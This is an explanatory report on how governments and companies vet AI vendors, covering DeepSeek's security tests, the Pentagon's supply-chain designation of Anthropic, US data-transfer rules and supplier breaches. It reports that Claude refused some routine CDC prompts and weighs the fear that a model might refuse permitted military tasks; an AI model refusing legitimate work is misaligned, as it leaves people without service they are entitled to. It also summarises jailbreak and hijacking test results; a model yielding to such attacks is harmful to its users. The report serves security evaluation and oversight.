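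The testers also sent openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. Jailbreaking matters less to a ministry than hijacking does, because its staff have little reason to ask for malware, but it is a greater concern for an agency that builds a public chatbot, since a stranger could make it produce something dangerous or embarrassing.

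DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. An official who asks a model to summarise Taiwan's history could pass on such a claim without noticing.

CAISI's choice of comparison models makes it hard to say why DeepSeek did badly. Of the four US models, only gpt-oss has downloadable weights. The other three run on their developers' servers, where filters outside the model can stop an attack. A comparison with open-weight models from Europe or from smaller American developers would show more clearly how much of the weakness is specific to DeepSeek and how much is common among models whose developers spend less on safeguards. The cause may not matter to a buyer who only wants a secure model, but it should matter to a legislator who wants to ban models by nationality, because such a ban would not cover a French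 model with the same weakness.

The political test also looked only for Beijing's narratives, so it can show that DeepSeek's models favour them, but not that the US models are neutral. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". The testers also compared prices, which have no bearing on security. None of this makes the hijacking figures wrong, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a modest bias in the test to explain.

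CAISI's results are also more than a year old, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. CAISI found that the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. Chinese models have improved a great deal since then, as the House committees' findings on Zhipu's exploit-building model suggest. An agency choosing a model in December 2026 should rerun CAISI's tests on current models rather than rely on the old figures.

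### The dispute over what the Pentagon may do with Claude

Anthropic had passed the US government's checks before the Pentagon barred it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then cleared it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

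In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI would make possible, so a use could be lawful and still wrong.

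Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saw the restrictions as a private company's attempt to gain a veto over military operations. The concern has some merit, because a commander who has planned an operation around a tool needs to know that the supplier will not object halfway through. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

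On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that using the act would have implied that the company was essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

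### The legal powers and the evidence

Hegseth's formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March and relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from a 2018 law on federal purchasing, and its definition covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. These differences in wording help explain why two courts later disagreed.

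Under section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and notify Congress. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Instead, Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the reasons for designating the company in a four-page memo. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. One obvious option was to let the contract end and buy another company's model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with that switch.

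Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic answered with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that once it delivers a model for use on military systems, it cannot change the model, shut it down or see the prompts. To update Claude, it has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By August the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The government's remaining objection was that Anthropic had lost its "trust" through hostile statements to the press.

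The Pentagon's conduct also weakened its case. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. A government that expected Anthropic to commit sabotage would probably not have invited the company to help look for weaknesses in critical software.

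### What contractors had to do

How much business with Anthropic a defence contractor had to give up depended on which government statement it followed. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, might use Claude to write software for a fighter jet and to run its payroll. Under Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, it could do no business with Anthropic. But Lin explained that section 3252 does not give Hegseth that power, because it covers only suppliers to sensitive military systems. The government's lawyers later described the legal effect of the section 3252 letter in those narrower terms, under which the ban would cover the fighter software but not the payroll.

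On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and extended the prohibition to all defence contracts. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) warned contractors that they might also receive instructions from the larger companies they supplied. A small subcontractor would probably comply without asking whether the law required it, so the designation's effects could extend beyond its legal scope.

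Separating military from civilian work is harder for software than for payroll. If the manufacturer's engineers use Claude to write navigation code for an airliner, and the company later reuses that code in a military transport plane, it is unclear whether the company has used Claude for Pentagon work. A cautious company might drop Claude altogether, which is close to what Hegseth originally ordered.

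### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in San Francisco over section 3252 and in Washington over section 4713, because the two laws provide for different courts. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the orders of 27 February, and the government appealed. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force, and A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* reminded contractors that they still had duties under it.

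On 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit refused to suspend that designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported, so they sped up the case.

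Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her view that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" if anyone had asked. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. A government lawyer said the department intended to finish phasing it out by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

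On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was an adversary or had bad intentions. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. On this reading, to "manipulate" a product includes arranging or controlling how it works, even if the supplier does so openly.

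Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a reprint of a US news report. Her reading fits the purpose of a supply-chain law better. A buyer needs special protection from flaws it cannot see when it signs the contract, but if a vendor states a restriction openly, the buyer can choose another vendor.

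Anthropic's technical evidence shows that the company cannot interfere with a model the military already has, but the majority fears how Anthropic might train the next one. Unwanted refusals do occur. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. But the agency was not using the government version, Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem, and Lin found no sign of malice. The Pentagon's tests of each new model should also catch most refusals of routine tasks, though they would be less likely to catch a refusal that appeared only in rare battlefield conditions.

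### Where the case stood in late 2026

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, with either the same three judges or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's argument that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The argument has some force because most software restricts its users in some way, but the Pentagon would still have to show that a restriction threatened national security.

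The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

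For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The designation has not ruined the company, which had warned that it could lose billions of dollars. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Lin's March order may have helped by blocking the broader ban within a month.

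The Pentagon has meanwhile broadened its stated objection. The day after the share sale, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost and so a weak source. Such a ban would go well beyond the two restrictions in the court record. Either Anthropic has hardened its position since the negotiations, or Michael described the terms incorrectly and the Pentagon was still overstating what the company had refused to do.

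### How the two cases compare

| | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged risk | A foreign state obtains data; the model is easy to hijack; its answers are slanted | The vendor limits or changes what the military can do with the model |
| Main evidence | The company's privacy policy, South Korea's findings, CAISI's tests | A four-page memo, the vendor's terms and its public statements |
| Procedure | Regulators' investigations, an official direction, an act of Congress | Social media posts, then formal notices |
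| Chance to respond first | Yes, in Italy's inquiry | An ultimatum, but no hearing on the alleged risk |
| Way back | In South Korea, a change in its practices | Reconsideration by the Pentagon; the courts |

The evidence against DeepSeek is better because outsiders can check more of it. Anyone can read its privacy policy, and anyone with suitable computers can download the weights and repeat a hijacking test. The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product rested on how Michael interpreted the company's attitude. No one doubted that Anthropic's restrictions existed. They gave the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, but did not justify telling an aircraft manufacturer to change its payroll software.

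Anthropic nonetheless had stronger legal protection than DeepSeek. As an American company, it could claim constitutional rights to free speech and fair procedure, and it could afford to pursue two lawsuits at once. The Pentagon's internal review offered less protection, since Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the same department that had designated it a supply chain risk. MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the department upheld its decision in June. In its court brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the Pentagon's written determination until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

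The remedies also differ. DeepSeek could satisfy South Korea's regulator by changing where it sent prompts, but no change in its practices would remove the concern about Chinese intelligence law, because it is a Chinese company. A ministry can largely avoid that problem by running the model weights itself. Anthropic could probably have ended its dispute by accepting "all lawful uses". Its critics therefore see the contract term as the company's choice, while its supporters see the pressure to drop it as coercion.

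### Contract terms for every AI vendor

The US government has also proposed writing its demands into its purchasing rules. Around the time of the Anthropic dispute, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted terms for AI contracts. The law firm HSF Kramer says the terms would, among other conditions, give the government free use of any AI it buys for all "lawful government purposes". The terms were still a proposal in late June 2026.

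Such a term would make a vendor's usage policy a vetting criterion. A developer that insisted on any restriction beyond the law could not sell to the agencies that used the term. That would be fairer than the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, because every company would know the condition in advance and could decline it without being called a threat to national security. But when a developer refuses to allow a use because its model makes too many mistakes, the refusal is a useful warning, and a developer that had to permit every lawful use would have less reason to give one.

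The term would not make a vendor's model secure. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that allows almost any use, so on permitted uses alone it would be a more acceptable supplier than Anthropic. A purchasing rule that gave permitted uses too much weight could favour a model that does whatever its user asks, even if it also follows instructions in a stranger's email.

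## The US Justice Department's rule on sending Americans' data to foreign vendors

The government bans on DeepSeek and Anthropic do not apply to an American company that works only for private customers. The main rule for a shop or hospital that wants to send people's data to a Chinese AI supplier is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which took effect on 8 April 2025. The program, which does not single out AI vendors, restricts deals based on the type of data, the number of Americans the data covers and the recipient's ties to six countries.

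President Biden ordered the rule in February 2024, out of concern that foreign governments could buy data useful for blackmail and espionage. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule's official text, says that WIRED reporters bought phone-location data from a US broker. They found signals from up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores US nuclear weapons, and could follow people's routines off the base.

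The rule applies even when Americans consent to share their data. The department refused to exempt such data because it thinks that many individual choices to share created the risk. It compared the rule with export controls, which do not let a company decide whether a foreign adversary may have its technology.

### Which data counts

The rule covers six kinds of sensitive personal data, generally only in bulk. A company reaches the bulk threshold if it gives one recipient access to data on enough Americans within 12 months, whether in one deal or several.

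| Type of data | Threshold | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people | DNA sequences, genetic test results |
| Other "omic" data | More than 1,000 people | Large-scale analyses of a person's proteins or RNA |
| Biometric identifiers | More than 1,000 people | Face scans, fingerprints, voice prints |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices | A phone's position to within 1,000 metres |
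| Health data | More than 10,000 people | Diagnoses, test results, exercise logs |
| Financial data | More than 10,000 people | Card purchases, bank statements, credit reports |
| Linked personal identifiers | More than 100,000 people | A name with a Social Security number or an IP address |
| Government-related data | Any amount | Phone locations at listed sensitive sites; data marketed as being about government staff |

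If a collection mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. For example, the health records of 5,000 patients are not bulk data on their own, but they become bulk data if the same collection includes the locations of 1,500 of the patients' phones.

The rule covers anonymised and encrypted data and counts it in the same way as readable data, presumably because an intelligence service may be able to identify people by matching one data set with another.

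AI services often receive linked identifiers. The rule's list of identifiers includes government ID numbers, device numbers, contact details, advertising IDs, passwords and IP addresses. A single identifier does not count, but two that refer to the same person usually do. The main exception is for contact and demographic details linked only to each other. The rule therefore does not cover a list of a million names and email addresses unless it also includes each person's IP address.

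### Which recipients count

The six "countries of concern" are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule restricts deals with their governments and with "covered persons". A foreign company is a covered person if it is organised or has its main place of business in one of these countries, or if these governments or other covered persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's test requires majority ownership, so a stake of exactly 50% would not meet it.

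Foreign individuals are covered if they live mainly in a country of concern or work for its government or a covered company. Unlike the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, the rule does not cover people based on citizenship alone. A Chinese citizen in Ohio counts as a US person, and a Russian citizen living in France is not covered unless she works for such a government or company. The attorney general can also designate anyone likely to act for a country of concern, including an American company.

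### Sales of data and contracts for services

The rule bans data brokerage with covered persons. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or making a similar commercial deal, where the recipient did not collect the data from the people it describes. The rule also bans vendor, employment and investment agreements that would give covered persons bulk genomic or other "omic" data.

Other vendor, employment and investment agreements are only "restricted", meaning they may go ahead if the American party meets security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The distinction makes sense because a company can limit what a vendor sees but usually loses control of data it sells.

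### A chatbot supplier half-owned by a Chinese company

Suppose an online furniture shop in Denver has 150,000 American customers and wants a chatbot to answer questions about their orders. The chatbot's supplier is a Singapore company, and a company in Shenzhen owns exactly half of it. The shop would send the supplier each customer's name, email address and IP address, and the text of the chat.

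The data is covered because the IP addresses turn an exempt contact list into linked identifiers, and 150,000 exceeds the 100,000 threshold. The supplier is a covered person because it is foreign and a Chinese company owns half of it. The contract is a vendor agreement, which the rule defines as the supply of goods or services, including cloud computing, for payment or something else of value. The supplier's systems would read the data, so this is a restricted transaction.

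The exemption for financial services probably does not cover the shop's use of the chatbot. It extends to identifiers that a company passes on as an incidental part of online sales, so an American marketplace can send a buyer's delivery address to a merchant in China, for instance. But the shop does not need a Chinese-owned chatbot to sell a sofa to someone in Ohio. In a similar example from the Department of Justice, the exemption does not apply to a US bank that keeps records of payments between Americans at a data centre in a country of concern.

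To go ahead with the contract, the shop must:

- meet CISA's security requirements;
- verify who the supplier is and who owns it, and log what data it receives, how and for what use;
- write policies on compliance and security, and have a responsible employee certify them every year;
- have an independent auditor, who cannot be a covered person, examine the arrangement every year;
- keep its records, including the audit reports, for at least 10 years.

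If the shop replaces CISA's requirements with safeguards of its own, even ones it considers just as good, the contract becomes a prohibited transaction.

CISA's requirements include access controls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted CISA Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions under Executive Order 14117*. CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* explains that good computer security is not enough, because the measures must also prevent covered persons from accessing data that is "linkable, identifiable, unencrypted, or decryptable using commonly available technology".

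This is much harder for a chatbot than for a storage service. A supplier that only stores backups never needs to read them, so the shop can encrypt the files and keep the key, but a chatbot has to read a message to answer it. The shop could replace each name, email address and IP address with a random code before sending anything, and keep the list that matches codes to customers. The supplier would then learn only that customer 48213 wants to return a sofa. But customers also type their names and addresses into the chat, so the shop would have to filter the text too, and filters miss some of these details. A restriction of this kind may amount to a ban on AI services that need to know who the customer is.

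### How one different fact changes the answer

If the supplier were incorporated only in Delaware, the shop could sign the contract without any of these duties, even if the Shenzhen company still owned half of the supplier. The ownership test applies only to foreign companies, and a company organised solely under US law is a US person unless the attorney general designates it.

The supplier would then have duties too. If it employed engineers in Shenzhen who could read bulk data, their employment would be a restricted transaction, and it could not sell the chats to its Chinese owner at all. Compliance therefore depends on the supplier policing its own dealings with the company that owns half of it, though a cautious customer would still ask about them.

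Other changes to the original case would also alter the result.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The shop sends only names and email addresses | Outside the rule, because contact details alone do not count |
| Only 90,000 of the customers are Americans | Outside the rule, because the data is below the threshold |
| The company in Shenzhen owns 49% | Outside the rule, unless other covered persons own at least 1% or the attorney general designates the supplier |
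| The shop runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers | Outside the rule, if no covered person can reach the data |
| The chats include the genetic test results of 200 customers | Prohibited |
| The supplier pays for a licence to train its own models on the chats | Prohibited as data brokerage |

A clause that lets a supplier train on a customer's data can be easy to overlook in a long contract. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, a US company licenses bulk location data from self-driving cars to its parent in a country of concern, which wants the data to develop AI. The department treats this as prohibited brokerage. If the shop got a cheaper chatbot in return for letting the supplier keep the chats for training, the department could argue that the service contract was really a sale of data. The shop could reply that the definition of brokerage excludes vendor agreements,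 but forbidding training would be safer.

Free chatbots raise a similar difficulty. An employee might paste a spreadsheet of 120,000 customers into DeepSeek's free app. DeepSeek is a covered person because it is a Chinese company, but the employee paid it nothing, so the department would have to argue that the data itself was the "other consideration" that makes this a vendor agreement or a commercial transfer.

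### When access to a model is access to its training data

A company can transfer personal data by handing over a model that has memorised it. In the rule's main example, a US subsidiary of a company headquartered in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk data about Americans. The chatbot can repeat their health data when it answers questions, and the subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company.

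The department accepts that a licence to use a chatbot does not necessarily give access to the training data. But it prohibits this licence because the subsidiary "knows or should know" that users can extract the data, and because some of those users are covered persons. The prohibition applies even though disclosing health data is not the chatbot's main purpose and the licence never mentions the data.

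A developer that trains a model on patients' records therefore has good reason to test whether the model repeats them. If thorough tests find nothing, the developer can argue that it had no reason to expect a leak. If it never tests, its position is weaker, because not knowing that the model could leak records is no defence if it should have known.

The example does not settle how much data a model has to reveal for the rule to apply. Suppose a hospital's model, trained on 50,000 records, repeats three of them to a persistent user. The hospital could argue that three records are far below the threshold of 10,000. The department could answer that the rule defines access as the ability to obtain data, and that a more persistent user might extract the rest. The answer probably depends on whether tests show that the other 49,997 records can be extracted too.

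The rule excludes data that is lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media, so most general-purpose models pose less of a problem to the extent that developers train them on public web pages. The exclusion would not cover stolen medical records posted online, or private records that a company uses to adapt a general model to its own business.

In a second example, an online gambling company trains an algorithm on its customers' identifiers to pick out impulsive people for targeted advertising. A US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern licenses the algorithm because it knows the algorithm can reveal the raw data, then shares it with its parent. The department calls this evasion, which the rule prohibits separately. Because the parent receives the algorithm itself, it can search for the data for as long as it likes, without the gambling company's filters or logs.

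The same would be true of anyone who downloaded an open-weight model trained on private records. But brokerage must be a commercial transaction. In another of the rule's examples, an American researcher and a colleague in a country of concern exchange genomic data to write a joint paper, which is not brokerage because nobody pays. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights for free could make the same argument, although it would expose the data to far more people.

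### Enforcement

The department phased in the rule. According to Mondaq, it announced that it would generally not bring civil cases until 9 July 2025, except for "egregious, willful violations". The duties to run a compliance programme and commission audits began on 6 October 2025. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, where the Department of Justice's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* contained the full list of definitions.

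When the department issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $50,000 chatbot contract, the maximum would therefore have been $368,136. A person who wilfully breaks the rule can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

Companies largely check their own compliance, however. The shop in Denver decides whether its contract is covered, and its auditor reports to the shop, not the government. The department can demand the records, but it first needs a reason to look. Some companies must report without being asked, including US companies that engage in restricted transactions involving cloud computing and are at least 25% owned by covered persons. The Delaware supplier might therefore have to file a report each year.

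A company unsure how the rule applies to a specific deal can ask the department for an advisory opinion, which the department tries to give within 30 days. The company can also apply for a licence to do something the rule would otherwise forbid, and the department aims to decide within 45 days.

### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data abroad according to how well the destination protects it. A company may send data without special safeguards if the European Commission has decided that the destination's protection is adequate, as it has for Japan but not for China. For other countries, the company normally needs safeguards such as standard contract clauses, and it must check that local law will let the recipient honour them. A French shop that wanted to use DeepSeek's hosted service would find it hard to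 meet these requirements, because DeepSeek cannot promise to refuse a lawful demand from Chinese intelligence.

The GDPR has no bulk threshold, so its transfer rules would protect even one French customer's name and email address, but Chinese ownership alone does not trigger those rules. If a Chinese-owned supplier kept the data in France and nobody outside Europe could see it, there would probably be no transfer to assess. The US rule would still treat a foreign supplier in that position as a covered person.

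American vendors can also fail the European test. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. The US rule applies only to six named adversaries, so an American company can send the same data to a vendor in a friendly country with weak privacy laws.

### What the rule leaves out

Small collections of data can be valuable to a spy. For example, the health records of 5,000 people who live near a weapons factory are below the rule's threshold, and they count as government-related data only if someone markets them that way. The rule adds up the data a company sends to one supplier, but not the data it sends to unrelated suppliers. Three unrelated suppliers could therefore each receive data on 50,000 different customers, provided the company had not divided the work to evade the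 rule.

The rule also excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. It would not stop an American company from sending DeepSeek its entire source code, a list of unpatched flaws or the design of a missile part. Export law would forbid some of this, and contracts might forbid more, but a company that checked only the Data Security Program would miss the danger.

Resale through third countries is a more obvious way round the rule, and the department has partly dealt with it. If an American company sells bulk genomic data to a European buyer, the contract must forbid the buyer from reselling it to a country of concern or a covered person. The seller must report any known or suspected breach within 14 days. This makes the seller more alert to resale, but the safeguard still depends on the buyer's honesty and on the seller finding out about breaches.

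That requirement applies to sales of data, not to contracts with vendors. In one of the Department of Justice's examples, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genomic data with a foreign cloud company that is not a covered person. The cloud company hires people who live in a country of concern to manage the database. The rule restricts neither the storage contract nor the employment, as long as the American company did not set up the arrangement to evade the rule. It would have prohibited the American company from employing the same people directly.

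The rule can have perverse results for a company choosing a chatbot. It covers a Singapore supplier half-owned by a Chinese company, even if all the supplier's staff and computers are in Singapore. But it does not cover a supplier with no Chinese owners, even if that supplier later hires a support team in Shenzhen that can read every chat without the customer's knowledge.

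## Suppliers, connected tools and outside models that handle a frontier system's data

A company that vets its AI vendor may still not know who handles its data, because the vendor has its own suppliers. These can include cloud hosts, analytics firms, contractors who test models, and other AI developers. A supplier that handles customers' data on the vendor's behalf is called a sub-processor. The company usually has no contract with the sub-processors and relies on the vendor to check them.

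### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI hired an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had broken into part of its systems and copied customer data. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later, and OpenAI publicly disclosed the breach the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025).

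The attacker may have obtained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account ID numbers, but no prompts, answers, passwords or payment details. These details could help a fraudster, because a fake email from OpenAI is more convincing if it quotes the developer's real account number. OpenAI first said the breach affected only API users, then corrected this in December to include some ChatGPT users who had contacted the help centre or logged in to the developer site.

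The announcement does not describe how OpenAI vetted Mixpanel, so it is unclear whether a better security audit would have found the weakness. OpenAI could also have asked whether Mixpanel needed people's names. An analytics firm can count page visits using random codes, and a thief who stole only those codes would have learned much less.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for all of them. OpenAI's announcement does not list the new requirements.

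A supplier can also cause harm without receiving any data. In 2026 an attack on TanStack, a collection of free packages that programmers build into their software, affected the keys OpenAI uses to prove that its apps are genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* says that the company found no malicious software signed with its certificates, but it had to re-sign its computer and phone apps. A list of sub-processors would not normally include such a package, because its developers don't handle customer data.

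### A contractor's access to Mythos Preview

The reported breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 was potentially more serious, because outsiders reached the model itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, and had used it regularly since. The article relied on documents and one unnamed source. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

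One member of the group worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that this person's job only partly explained the access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and said it had detected no compromise of its own systems.

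The contractor's employee did not need to be one of Anthropic's selected Project Glasswing partners to get access to the model. The Next Web described the person as still employed by the contractor, so a rule that cancels access when staff leave would not have helped. Anthropic needed a way to notice when an authorised account was being used for unauthorised work. If Bloomberg's source is right, the group used the model for two weeks without losing access, which suggests nobody was checking whether its requests looked like evaluation work.

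In its statements that week, Anthropic announced an investigation but no new rules for contractors. It now requires some cyber defenders to use short-lived access keys and undergo background checks. These measures would make borrowed access less useful, but the published conditions apply to customers, not to Anthropic's contractors.

### How companies approve suppliers

A customer usually starts with the vendor's list of sub-processors. The security page for Cursor, an AI coding tool, has an unusually detailed list. It names 13 suppliers, roughly in order of importance, and explains what each does with customers' code. For example, Amazon's cloud service sees and stores code, while the network company Cloudflare sees it but doesn't store it. The search company Exa receives web searches that may be based on the code.

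The list also shows that choosing a model does not fully determine who receives the data. If a programmer selects a Google model, Cursor may still send some material to OpenAI or Anthropic for background tasks such as summaries. An administrator can prevent this by block-listing those companies' models. Even when programmers use their own OpenAI account keys, their requests go through Cursor's servers first.

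Security audits provide some independent evidence. Cursor has a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside accountant examines whether a company's chosen security controls worked over a period of months. The report might show that Cursor promptly removed former employees' access. It does not certify that the product is free of flaws, and it can exclude a supplier's controls, which the customer must then check separately. Cursor also promises at least one outside penetration test a year, but advises customers in highly sensitive environments to be cautious with any AI tool.

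Vendors can use contracts to limit what a supplier does with data. Cursor's *Privacy and data governance* says that its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI forbid those companies from storing prompts and answers or training on them. These limits apply when "Privacy Mode" is on, as it is by default for enterprise teams. However, a breach is hard to detect from outside, because a model provider that secretly kept a prompt would return the same answer as one that deleted it.

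Customers also need to know when the list changes. Under the EU's GDPR, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's permission to use sub-processors. If the permission is general, the vendor must tell the customer about any addition or replacement and give it a chance to object. Many contracts let a customer who objects leave the service but do not require the vendor to drop the supplier. A bank with thousands of users might persuade the vendor to make an exception, but a small firm would probably have to accept the supplier or find another product.

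### The limits of security summaries and retention promises

A short summary can mislead even a careful customer. Guidance for government programmers from Defra, the UK's environment department, describes one privacy setting in Cursor as keeping all code off Cursor's servers. According to Cursor's own page, the code still passes through those servers but is not stored there permanently. The difference matters if an attacker has access to a server while the code is passing through it.

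Cursor's documents also contradict each other about whether stored embeddings can reveal a customer's code. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of pieces of code. Cursor creates them to search large projects and stores them with a supplier called Turbopuffer. The privacy document says that nobody can turn these numbers back into source code, but the security page says that researchers have reversed embeddings in some cases and that an intruder could learn something about a customer's code. It is safer to rely on the security page.

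"Zero data retention", a promise not to keep prompts and answers, has exceptions too. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that model providers may run automated checks for misuse and store a conversation that triggers one. Some models have no zero-retention agreement, and Cursor either labels them or requires an administrator to turn them on. The *Privacy and Security* page for Zed, another coding tool, lists a similar exception for certain Anthropic models.

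These exceptions reflect a conflict between the two kinds of vetting. A customer worried about its data wants the developer to keep no records, while a developer worried about distillation or hacking needs records to see what its customers are doing. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Automated checks can catch a single dangerous request without keeping it, but to catch distillation, the system has to retain some information about earlier requests.

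### A Chinese model inside an American coding product

In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model it presented as its own work. Within hours, a developer inspected the software's network traffic and found that the model's identifier referred to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a Cursor executive then confirmed the connection and that co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that not mentioning it had been a mistake.

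Cursor estimated that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 had gone into Kimi and that the rest was its own. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which Cursor published after the launch, the company first trained Kimi further on a large collection of code. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor then used reinforcement learning in realistic programming sessions.

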